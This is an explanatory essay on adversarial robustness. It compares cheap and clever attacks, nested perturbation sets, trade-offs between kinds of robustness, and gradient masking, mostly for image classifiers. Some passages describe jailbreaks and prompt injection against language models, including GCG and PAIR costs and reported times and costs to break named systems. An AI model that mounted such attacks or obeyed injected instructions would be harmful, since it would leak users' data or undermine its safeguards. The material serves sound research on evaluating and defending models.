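# Do defences tuned against clever attacks leave cheap attacks open?

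## What makes an attack cheap or clever?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working as its designers intended while someone tries to make it fail. The term is used in machine learning. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers were already fooling spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. The underlying problem is much older and also affects locks, bank cards and ciphers. Builders have to choose which attacks to test against, and a defence that does well against those may do badly against others.

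Sometimes a defence fails against a much simpler attack than its builders had in mind. One common way to harden an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into fixed categories, is to train it against tiny, mathematically optimised changes to the pixels. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that this training did not protect classifiers against pictures that were merely rotated and shifted a little. Other defences fail against attacks tailored to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences for language models, most of which had let almost nothing through in their designers' own tests. Attacks fitted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

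### How an attack on a model works

A classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each category. During training, a program compares the scores with the right answer and computes the loss, a number that is large when the classifier is badly wrong. It also computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss changes as each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters, changes. The program then adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times.

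An attacker can use the same method but hold the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and nudge the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. After enough steps, the picture still shows a stop sign to any human driver, but the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. An input altered to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example.

The exercise needs a limit, since anyone can "fool" a classifier by swapping the picture for a different one. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation set: all the changed versions of an input that the attacker may submit. The usual choice for images is every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. On a popular collection of small photographs, ε is often 8/255, so a colour value on the scale from 0 to 255 may move by at most 8. The attacker's problem is then

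$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y)$$

where x is the original picture, S(x) its perturbation set, f the classifier, y the correct label and L the loss.

The attacker's problem depends on S. For rotations and shifts, S contains every version of the picture that one angle and two offsets can produce, so the attacker searches over three numbers instead of the thousands involved in pixel noise. Attacks that make the same kind of change form an attack family, so rotations and shifts belong to one family and pixel noise to another. A small rotation looks harmless to a person but can change many pixel values by a lot, which puts the rotated picture far outside the set of faint pixel noise. Training on one set therefore doesn't directly train the model against the other.

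Random testing is a poor substitute for this kind of search because it can easily miss a rare fault that an attacker would look for deliberately. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault.

Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer attacks the model during training and adds the altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. NIST counts it among the most promising defences, though it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The developer still has to decide which attacks to train on.

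### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The perturbation set is part of the capabilities. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Some black-box services return a score for every possible answer, so the attacker can see whether a failed attempt came close, while others return only the answer. Grey-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

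Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only some replaceable secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply this assumption to machine learning and call for testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In their view, a defence must at least resist attackers who don't know it exists, but doing so doesn't show that it can resist adaptive attacks.

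The threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues propose that an attack from outside the stated threat model can be important research but does not refute a defence whose designers never claimed to stop it. By this rule, rotated pictures did not break pixel-noise training, but the twelve language-model defences were broken because they failed at the task their designers had set them. This distinction is little help to someone relying on the classifier, who wanted it to recognise stop signs, not just to resist pixel noise.

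Attackers use text against language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers give these models safeguards, which are training or filtering meant to stop them from giving harmful help. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get round the safeguards. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Somebody else plants instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model will read while working for the user, and the model may then leak private data or delete files.

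Gradients are less useful for attacking language models than image classifiers, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, and a small change of wording can shift the model's behaviour a long way in an unexpected direction. Simple programs find adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than any human could, but Nasr and colleagues report that human experts routinely beat programs at attacking language models. So a "clever" attack on a classifier is typically an optimisation run, while one on a chatbot is quite often written by hand.

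### The parts of the price

Attack cost is what an attacker needs to make an attack work: time, skill, money, computing, queries (inputs the attacker must submit) and access (how much of the system the attacker must see or control). A cheap attack, such as rotating an image or telling a chatbot that the user has permission, needs little skill, computing or access. Devising a clever attack takes optimisation, expert knowledge or special access.

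An attack can need a lot of computation but little human ingenuity, or the reverse. GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, searches for a short string of text that makes a model comply when the attacker adds it to a request. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about a quarter of a million queries to optimise 20 tokens, the word fragments that such models process. GCG also needs the model's parameters and specialised hardware. Apart from tuning, it takes fairly little human ingenuity, because the program does the searching. A person who talks a chatbot out of its rules needs only a browser and doesn't use parameters or gradients, but the work takes skill and patience, and people differ a good deal in how well they do it.

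An attacker can sometimes save one resource by using more of another. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, measured an attack called PAIR, which saves human effort by having one language model write and refine requests until another complies. Each successful jailbreak took an average of 34 seconds, 366 megabytes of ordinary memory and about three cents in fees.

The time and money an attack takes also depend on the target. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) put the time to a jailbreak at 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported that its testers broke Grok 4.5 and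 Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions.

### Cost, strength and harm

An expensive attack is not necessarily a strong one. Strength is usually measured by the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeds. These two rates can differ widely. For example, if an attack works on one attempt in ten and attempts are independent, its success rate per attempt is 10%, but an attacker who can try 22 times on each target will succeed against about 90% of targets, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

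Cheap attacks can be very strong. Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe on early bank cards with only a household iron, videotape and cardboard, according to SC Magazine's *Twenty years of smartcards and smartcard attacks*, and by the end of the 1980s counterfeit cards were a serious and growing threat. Smartcards, which carry a computer chip, were much harder to attack, but CESTI LETI, a French laboratory that tests them, still reminded its colleagues on a slide that powerful attacks are "not necessarily 'costly'".

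Researchers disagree about whether a defence is any more robust because attacks on it take more time or computing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues go further and say that a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of graphics chips offers nothing like the security of a good cipher, which no one has enough computing power to break. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, reports longer attack times as progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get round the earlier system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get round the later one's, about forty times as long.

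Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Whether a working attack exists depends on the defence, not on the attacker's budget, but the budget determines who can mount the attack. A nine-second delay stops nobody, while needing seven hours of a specialist's time stops most people, at least until the specialist publishes the attack.

Neither the cost of an attack nor its success rate measures the harm it does. An attacker might fool a virus scanner into passing a malicious program as safe or flagging a safe one as malicious, but may have no use for the second mistake. Testers of language models commonly count how often the model complies, but AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or of no use to a novice. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists success rate, the toxicity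 of the output, and the number of queries or time needed as separate measures. The distinction matters in practice because a cheap attack with a success rate of 95% may yield nothing that a search engine wouldn't, while an expensive one that rarely works may yield something dangerous.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The cost of an attack also depends on whether somebody has done it before. Discovery cost is the cost of finding an attack the first time, and reuse cost is the cost of repeating it once it is known. Smartcard certifiers assess the two separately. Under the rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a laboratory scores each attack twice on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. The first score covers "identification", which means devising the attack, showing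 that it works and writing it up as a step-by-step script. The second covers "exploitation", in which a different attacker follows the script against another card. The laboratory then adds the two scores.

Identification and exploitation are scored on different scales. A few hours' work earns 1 point in identification and 3 in exploitation, and more than four months earns 6 and 10. Time earns more points in exploitation, presumably because every later attacker has to spend it again. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, the exploitation score is zero, however long the discovery took, because the script contains the key. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, describes the better arrangement, in which every device has its own key. Losing one key then compromises only one device, unless somebody finds an easy way to recover the others. GlobalPlatform's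 slides call that kind of scaling catastrophic.

ENISA assumes that the discoverer shares everything, and admits that this is the worst case, since rival criminal gangs may prefer to keep their methods secret. The assumption looks about right for jailbreaks, which people share on social media. The two times AISI reported fit the same division between reusing an attack and developing one. Finding and applying an already public weakness took 10 minutes, which is close to the effort of pure reuse, while developing a new jailbreak took 7 hours. The times come from different systems, so they give an idea of the gap but don't show one attack getting easier. A developer who hosts a model can close the gap by patching the weakness. Nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so attacks on those copies stay easy to reuse.

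An attack can be both clever and cheap, because a teenager can repeat in minutes what took a specialist weeks to devise. A defender who dismisses clever attacks as too difficult for ordinary criminals has considered only the effort of devising them.

After a defence passes a test, two questions remain. The first is about robustness transfer, the extent to which resistance to one attack family brings resistance to another. The second is how far the result applies to attacks that take much less or much more effort than those tested. The answers can differ. Random and optimised pixel noise belong to the same family but take very different amounts of effort, while rotating a picture takes about as much effort as blurring it but changes it in quite a different way.

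## When does resisting a strong attack guarantee resisting a weaker one?

If a classifier resists every input in one perturbation set, it also resists every input in any subset of that set. This guarantee depends only on which inputs the two sets contain, so it may not cover an attack that is "weaker" in the sense of taking less effort.

### Sets inside sets

The robust error of a classifier f over a perturbation set S is its expected worst-case loss:

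$$R(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]\right]$$

The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the maximum is 1 if the classifier gets even one picture in the set wrong. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the pictures the classifier will receive. A robust error of 30% therefore means a working attack exists for 30% of pictures. Papers usually report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error.

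Now suppose that A(x) lies inside B(x) for every picture x. Every choice open to an attacker in A is also open in B, so

$$\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq y]$$

and averaging both sides over all pictures gives R(f;A) ≤ R(f;B).

This proof holds however the attacker finds a picture. If the robust error over B really is 10%, then on the other 90% of pictures neither random guessing nor a year of optimisation will find anything in B that works. The proof doesn't cover attacks that use pictures outside B, even if they take no effort.

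Noise limits are the standard case of nested sets, since a picture within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using a different noise limit for each. The classifier trained at 8/255 got 43.1% of pictures right at that limit, 65.7% at 4/255 and 80.3% at 1/255, so its accuracy rose as the attack weakened, as the proof requires. But a classifier trained at 1/255 got 86.8% right at that limit, which shows that training for the weaker attack can do a good deal better than the guaranteed minimum. Hou and Liu's remedy is a single network that takes the noise limit as an extra input. It scored 87.5% at 1/255 and 45.2% at 8/255, but defenders rarely know in advance which limit to enter.

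### A worked example

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. The usual limit on the change to each value is 8/255. Researchers also often use a limit of 0.5 on the total Euclidean change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 makes a Euclidean change of

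$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

which is more than three times the Euclidean limit. An attacker with a Euclidean allowance of 0.5 can spend it all on one value, and 0.5 is about 16 times 8/255. Neither set fits inside the other, so robustness over one guarantees nothing about the other.

If each value can change by at most 2/255, the largest Euclidean change is 0.43, so every allowed change falls within a Euclidean limit of 0.5. A classifier must therefore do at least as well against the 2/255 noise as against Euclidean noise of up to 0.5. Consistent with this, *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, reports that its classifier scored 73.6% against the 2/255 noise and 65.3% against the Euclidean noise.

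Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along an edge between a dark area and a light one. If the contrast between them is 0.5, the values change by 0.5, again about 16 times the limit of 8/255. If the edge runs the full height of the picture, the shift changes 96 values (32 rows of three colours), for a Euclidean change of about 4.9, nearly ten times the Euclidean limit. A proof of robustness to either kind of noise therefore wouldn't cover the shift.

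### How the guarantee is lost

The most common problem is that neither set contains the other, as with noise and shifts. Enlarging the set the developer trains on doesn't help unless it grows to include the other. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found the same problem outside images. Training malware detectors against a gradient attack did not consistently help them against MalGuise, an attack based on tree search, and training against MalGuise gave no protection from the gradient attack. Raising the noise limit in training from 2/255 to 8/255 did not reliably improve robustness to MalGuise either.

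The guarantee also fails when developers fit a defence to one way of searching the set. Robust error is a maximum over a huge number of pictures. Nobody can usually compute it, so testers run an attack and count its successes, which can give a figure below the true error but never above it. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports an example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a Euclidean limit of 2, a classifier trained on pixel noise got 78.1% right against a gradient attack but only 14.0% against a search that used no gradients. The cause was gradient masking, which hides the signal that gradient attacks follow but leaves in place the inputs that fool the model. The classifier had never been robust over the whole set, so the result does not contradict the containment argument.

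Finally, the attacker may target another part of the system instead of the model. The proof covers the classifier and its inputs, but not the camera that takes the picture, the software that crops it or the program that acts on the answer. An attacker who can overwrite the classifier's answer could change "stop sign" to "speed limit" without an adversarial example.

### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

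A developer can try to restore the guarantee by training on both sets at once. The union of A and B contains each of them, so low robust error over the union would guarantee low robust error over each set. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can achieve this.

Their data are artificial. A coin toss decides whether the correct label y is +1 or −1. Each input then has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with some high probability, and d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution):

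$$x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

Take α = 2 and d = 200. Each weak feature is then a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of either +0.14 or −0.14, depending on the label. One weak feature is nearly useless alone, since its sign matches the label only about 56% of the time, but the sum of all 200 has the right sign about 98% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well by using the strong feature or by adding up the weak ones.

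One attacker can add noise of up to 2η, or 0.28, to every feature. This hardly affects a strong feature of +1 or −1, but it can move the average of every weak feature from +η to −η, so that their sum indicates the wrong label. A second attacker can concentrate the change in a few features, as long as the absolute changes add up to no more than 2. This attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can barely move the sum of the weak ones, which averages about 28. So there is a good classifier against each attacker, based on the strong feature for the first and on the weak features for the second.

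No classifier can do well against both. Suppose it receives an input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1. This could be a +1 input whose weak features the first attacker has reversed, or a −1 input whose strong feature the second attacker has flipped. The two cases look exactly alike and have opposite correct answers. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 to such an input, and b the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature indicates −1 and the weak ones +1. Its accuracies are

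$$\text{spread-out noise: }\tfrac12(1+a-b),\qquad \text{concentrated noise: }\tfrac12(1+b-a)$$

and they add up to 1 whatever a and b are. The average over the two attacks is 50%, no better than ignoring the input. Since each formula describes one particular attack from its set, the worst case can only be lower.

To model rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. They also let the strong feature vary a little around +1 or −1. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them has no effect. A classifier that ignores the 49 positions and adds up the remaining features is therefore immune to shifts, but noise defeats it. Relying on the strong feature instead would protect it against noise, but a shift could then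 hide that feature among the weak ones.

The proof shows that one unusual value hidden among N ordinary ones leaves a statistical trace that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A strong feature indicating +1 can then look like one indicating −1, and nearly the same argument as before applies. The average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks at the same rate.

With α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% against noise, and another does against shifts. Any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% averaged over the two attacks, so one with a 10% error against noise would get at least about 75% of inputs wrong against shifts.

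### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes weak features that are independent and interchangeable, a strong feature confined to one place, and a noise limit large enough to reverse all the weak features. Photographs don't meet these conditions, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and the shape, colour and lettering of a stop sign cover many pixels that move together when the picture shifts. Tramèr and Boneh warn that their data are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. People can read a stop sign despite faint noise or a slight tilt, so some rule that resists both must exist for such pictures.

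Even with the artificial data, the result depends on the limits. If the noise limit falls from 2η to 1.5η and the limit on concentrated changes rises from 2 to 3, Tramèr and Boneh can construct a classifier that gets at least 65% right against whichever attack is worse for each input. But no classifier can beat 50% against an attacker who mixes the two. Two thirds of the noise limit is enough to move the average of every weak feature to zero, and one third of the concentrated limit is enough to set the strong feature to zero, so the input contains no information about the label. These mixed inputs lie outside the union of the two sets, so robustness over the union doesn't cover them.

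Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, studied random rotations and shifts, which nobody has chosen to do damage. In their artificial data the weak features follow a pattern of plus and minus signs that a shift scrambles, while the strong feature stays where it is and is right with probability p. Their theorem says that if a classifier's error under noise is at most e, its accuracy after a random shift is at most

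$$1-\frac{m}{d}\left(1-\frac{e\,p}{1-p}\right)$$

where m is the size of the basic shift. They let p approach 1/2 and e approach 0, which for m = d/2 leaves an accuracy of 50%, and conclude that the two kinds of robustness can't both be high.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because p and e can't take those values together. The proof shows that e is at least (1−p)/p times the accuracy on unaltered inputs. That accuracy is at least 1−e, because the attacker can choose to leave an input unaltered. Together, these bounds give e ≥ 1−p, so when p is near 1/2, the error under noise is at least about 50%. When p is high, such as 0.95, there is no conflict, because a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right with probability p under both noise and shifts.

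Kamath and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than their theorem. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, training with increasingly large random rotations steadily reduced resistance to pixel noise. Adversarial training with increasing noise steadily reduced resistance to random rotations and shifts. So the trade-off appears even when no attacker chooses the worst angle, although some of the rotations were far larger than a slight tilt, up to 180°.

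Two kinds of robustness may also conflict more mildly, making them harder to combine but not incompatible. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) derives such a conflict between resisting noise and resisting changes of colour. For very small changes to an image, the loss rises in proportion to its gradient with respect to the pixels. Resisting noise therefore requires a small gradient overall, while resisting colour changes requires a gradient with no component in the directions that alter colour. But colour often helps distinguish the categories. A classifier that cannot use the redness of a tomato has to respond more strongly to shape and texture, which makes it more sensitive to noise.

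In the Euclidean case, the smallest possible gradient grows by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the direction that distinguishes the categories and the colour directions. It grows by only 15% at 60° but doubles at 30°. The derivation assumes very small changes, and real colour attacks make large ones, so it is more useful for explaining why a conflict might arise than for predicting how large the conflict would be.

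### Training against several families at once

Tramèr and Boneh also measured the trade-off on real images. For each training picture, they generated one attacked version with each family of attacks, then trained either on all of these versions or on the one with the highest loss. They tested the classifiers for union robustness, the share of inputs on which no attack from any tested family succeeds. The table gives their results for training on the worst attack.

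The specialist column shows scores for classifiers that were each trained and tested on only one attack family. If there were no trade-off, the best score a joint classifier could reach would be about the lowest of the specialists' scores. In the last column, the attacker could mix two families, for example a smaller rotation with fainter noise.

| Pictures and attack families | Lowest specialist score | Joint training: union robustness | Joint training: accuracy against mixed attacks |
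|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: pixel noise; rotations and shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| MNIST: three kinds of noise | 71.8% | 52.4% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10: pixel noise; rotations and shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10: pixel noise; concentrated noise | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The loss from joint training was usually between 5 and 10 percentage points, far less than the theorem would suggest. The large loss with three kinds of noise on MNIST came partly from gradient masking. Joint training was also much better than training on one family of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained only on pixel noise had a union robustness of 8.7% once rotations and shifts were allowed. Mixed attacks removed much of the gain from joint training, especially when they combined noise with a rotation.

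Some of the remaining loss looks like a failure of training rather than a limit set by the data. The joint classifiers for CIFAR-10 reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, and their accuracy fell only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the classifiers memorised pictures because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks. But they also point out that training missed an easy improvement. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture left black pixels at the border, so a program could send pictures with black borders to the rotation specialist and the rest to the noise specialist. This would have achieved the best possible average over the two attacks.

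The computation needed for this kind of training grows in proportion to the number of attack families. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that need less computation because they pick one attack at random or favour the attacks that the classifier handles worst. Even the second approach takes a lot of computation when there are many kinds of attack.

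Union robustness on a standard CIFAR-10 test with three kinds of noise has improved by only about two to four percentage points in seven years. *S2O*, which penalises correlations among a network's parameters, reports the best results so far, 59.9% with small limits and 37.5% with larger ones. Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 method scored 56.4% and 35.6% in the same comparison.

Attack families that differ more are harder to defend against together. Xie and colleagues trained classifiers on both noise and colour attacks, using CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories. One existing method, RAMP, scored 25.5% against pixel noise but 2.9% against a colour attack called ACE, while another, MNG, scored 4.7% and 30.3%. Xie and colleagues' own system predicts which kind of attack an input contains and sends it to a part of the network trained for that kind, much like the program that checks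 for black borders. It scored 13.6% against the noise and 37.4% against ACE, and averaged 31.9% over seven attacks, compared with 25.6% for the next best methods. They don't report union robustness, but it can't exceed the lowest score for any single attack, so it was at most 13.6%.

All these methods need the developer to know the attacks in advance. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a developer who learns of new ones after releasing the model. They prove a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks that doesn't require either set to contain the other:

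$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;M\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\Delta_1(x_i)+\Delta_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

Here Δ₁(x) and Δ₂(x) are the furthest the first and second attacks can move the model's raw scores for picture x. M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with those scores, and D allows for checking only n pictures. If neither attack can move the scores far, the model can't do much worse against one than against the other.

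The bound can't certify a model against an unknown attack, because computing it requires Δ for that attack. But it suggests penalising large changes in the scores during training, in the hope that they will also stay steady under new attacks. Dai and colleagues tried this on models trained on Euclidean noise, small spatial distortions and colour changes, one after another. The penalty raised union robustness by 5.48 percentage points. It also reduced the loss of resistance to old attacks that tends to occur when a model is trained on a new one.

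## Why can random search beat a defence that stops gradient attacks?

A gradient attack can fail because no allowed perturbation fools the model, or because one does but the attack can't find it. The tester sees the same result either way. Gradient masking causes the second kind of failure by hiding the gradient information the attack relies on. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as random search, may then do better.

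### How the signal disappears

In symbols, each step of the standard gradient attack is

$$x_{k+1}=P_S\big(x_k+\eta\,\nabla L(x_k)\big)$$

where xₖ is the current version of the picture, η sets the size of the step, and P_S moves the result back to the nearest point in the perturbation set S if the step has left it. If the gradient ∇L is zero, the new picture is the same as the old one, and more steps won't help.

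Rounding can stop a gradient attack. Suppose a system rounds its input to the nearest 0.1 and accepts it if the result is at least 0.5. It accepts an input of 0.47, which rounds to 0.5. An attacker wants the system to reject this input and can change it by up to 0.03. Small changes, to 0.469 or 0.471, still round to 0.5, so the gradient is zero. The same is true everywhere except at the jumps, such as 0.45, where the gradient doesn't exist. A gradient attack that starts at 0.47 therefore doesn't move.

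But any input from 0.44 up to 0.45 rounds to 0.4, and the system rejects it. The attacker can reach anything from 0.44 to 0.50, so a random draw succeeds with probability 0.01/0.06, or 1/6. Ten independent draws succeed with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac56\right)^{10}\approx 0.84$$

The rounding moved the system's threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 but didn't remove it.

An attacker who knows about the rounding needs only one try. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) describes an attack that runs the real defence to get its output, but replaces the rounding with a smooth function to compute the gradient. In this example, the gradient then shows that lowering the input lowers the result, and one step takes the input to 0.44.

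Blind guessing works here because there is only one number to guess. If ten such numbers all had to cross their thresholds, a random draw would succeed about once in 60 million tries, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. Practical random search changes one part of the picture at a time and keeps changes that lower the model's score for the right answer. If the score fell whenever one of the ten numbers crossed its threshold, this search would need about 60 tries on average.

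Some defences also spoil the gradient by altering the picture or the network at random for each input. A gradient computed for one random choice may then be useless for the next. A defence from 2018 resized and padded each picture by random amounts. It kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its designers tried, and they dismissed a stronger attack, which would cover more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over many random choices, and accuracy fell to zero.

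Finally, a model can be too confident to give a useful gradient. A classifier turns its raw scores zᵢ into probabilities pᵢ, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct category y. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

When the model is nearly certain, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is also close to 0. If the correct category leads another by 200 in raw score, the other's probability is at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. A developer could make the classifier look far more robust to this attack by multiplying all the scores by 1,000, which wouldn't change any of its answers.

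A network can block gradient attacks even if nobody designed it to. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained to read marks on ballots, because the networks' outputs had reached exactly 1 and 0. Changing the loss used in the attack gave it usable gradients.

The change builds on work by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They proposed a loss that uses the raw scores directly:

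$$L_{\text{ratio}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the loss stays the same.

The table shows how four of the tested CIFAR-10 classifiers did against pixel noise of about 8/255. Each figure is the percentage of pictures the classifier still got right, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The random search is Square Attack, which needs the model's scores but not its parameters.

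| Classifier | Designers' figure | Gradient attack, usual loss | Random search | Gradient attack, ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (2018) | 47.0 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.3 |
| Atzmon and colleagues' defence (2019) | 43.2 | 79.7 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| Pang and colleagues' defence (2020) | 31.4 | 89.5 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues' defence (2020) | 52.4 | 40.0 | 20.4 | 32.3 |

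Against standard adversarial training, random search was the weakest of the three attacks, as expected given that it has less information. On the next two classifiers, it beat the usual gradient attack by 32 and 54 percentage points, but the ratio-loss attack beat random search. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, because it made a separate attempt for each of the nine wrong categories. Random search therefore did well on these two classifiers mainly because the usual gradient attack was broken.

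In the last classifier, by contrast, each layer keeps only the strongest signals, so the scores jump as the picture changes, and neither loss fully restores the gradient. Random search remained the best of the three attacks.

### Nine defences from one conference

In the best-known study of masking, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masking. The study's new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially, within each paper's own threat model. The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

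One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, closely resembled the rounding example. It replaced each colour value with a row of on/off values, like marks on a thermometer that the liquid has or has not reached. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a gradient attack they had adapted to it. The new attack used a smooth function in place of the encoding and cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored about 50% at the same noise limit, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust. It had also weakened the attack used in training, so the classifier had not learned to resist a stronger one.

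In the designers' own tests, adversarial examples made for a different model, without any access to theirs, lowered accuracy to 67%. This was a clue, because an attack with full access had lowered it less.

Seven out of nine is not a reliable estimate of how common masking is, because the papers came from one conference in one year. One of the seven proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, which its developers said they hadn't intended as a defence. But more defences have failed since. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and note that an attack without gradients is often enough to break one.

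### Warning signs

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in 2019. Many of its checks look for results that should be impossible if the attacks are working properly:

- Random search finds fooling inputs that the gradient attack missed. Blind draws rarely find anything among thousands of pixel values, so an attack with a useful gradient should already have found these inputs. The suggested check is a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred pictures.
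- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. Someone who has the parameters can ignore them and run the black-box attack, so the extra knowledge can't make the best available attack weaker.
- An attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many. The longer attack could begin with the same step, and then has further chances to improve.
- Raising the noise limit doesn't raise the success rate. By the containment argument, every change that worked at the lower limit is still allowed.
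- An attack with no noise limit fails on some pictures. Such an attack could simply swap the picture for one from another category. Even a limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps finds more adversarial examples. The attack had stopped too early, and the accuracy measured before was too high.

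These signs show that an attack could be better, which doesn't always mean that the defence is weak. In Croce and Hein's tests on MNIST, random search beat every gradient attack on eight of nine classifiers, by between 0.6 and 5.6 percentage points. Gradient attacks reduced one of the eight to 94.9% accuracy and random search reduced it to 94.0%, but its designers had proved that no attack within the noise limit could take it below 93.3%. The gradient attacks had therefore missed some adversarial examples, but the classifier was almost as robust as it had seemed.

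Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every check on the list, and warn against following it blindly. Random search works poorly against randomised defences, because the scores change from one query to the next even when the picture doesn't. Croce and Hein tested a randomised classifier that got 78.6% of pictures right against random search but only 48.8% against averaged gradients. This kind of search also fails against a model that returns only its answer, with no scores. Other attacks can work from the answer alone, but they take many more queries.

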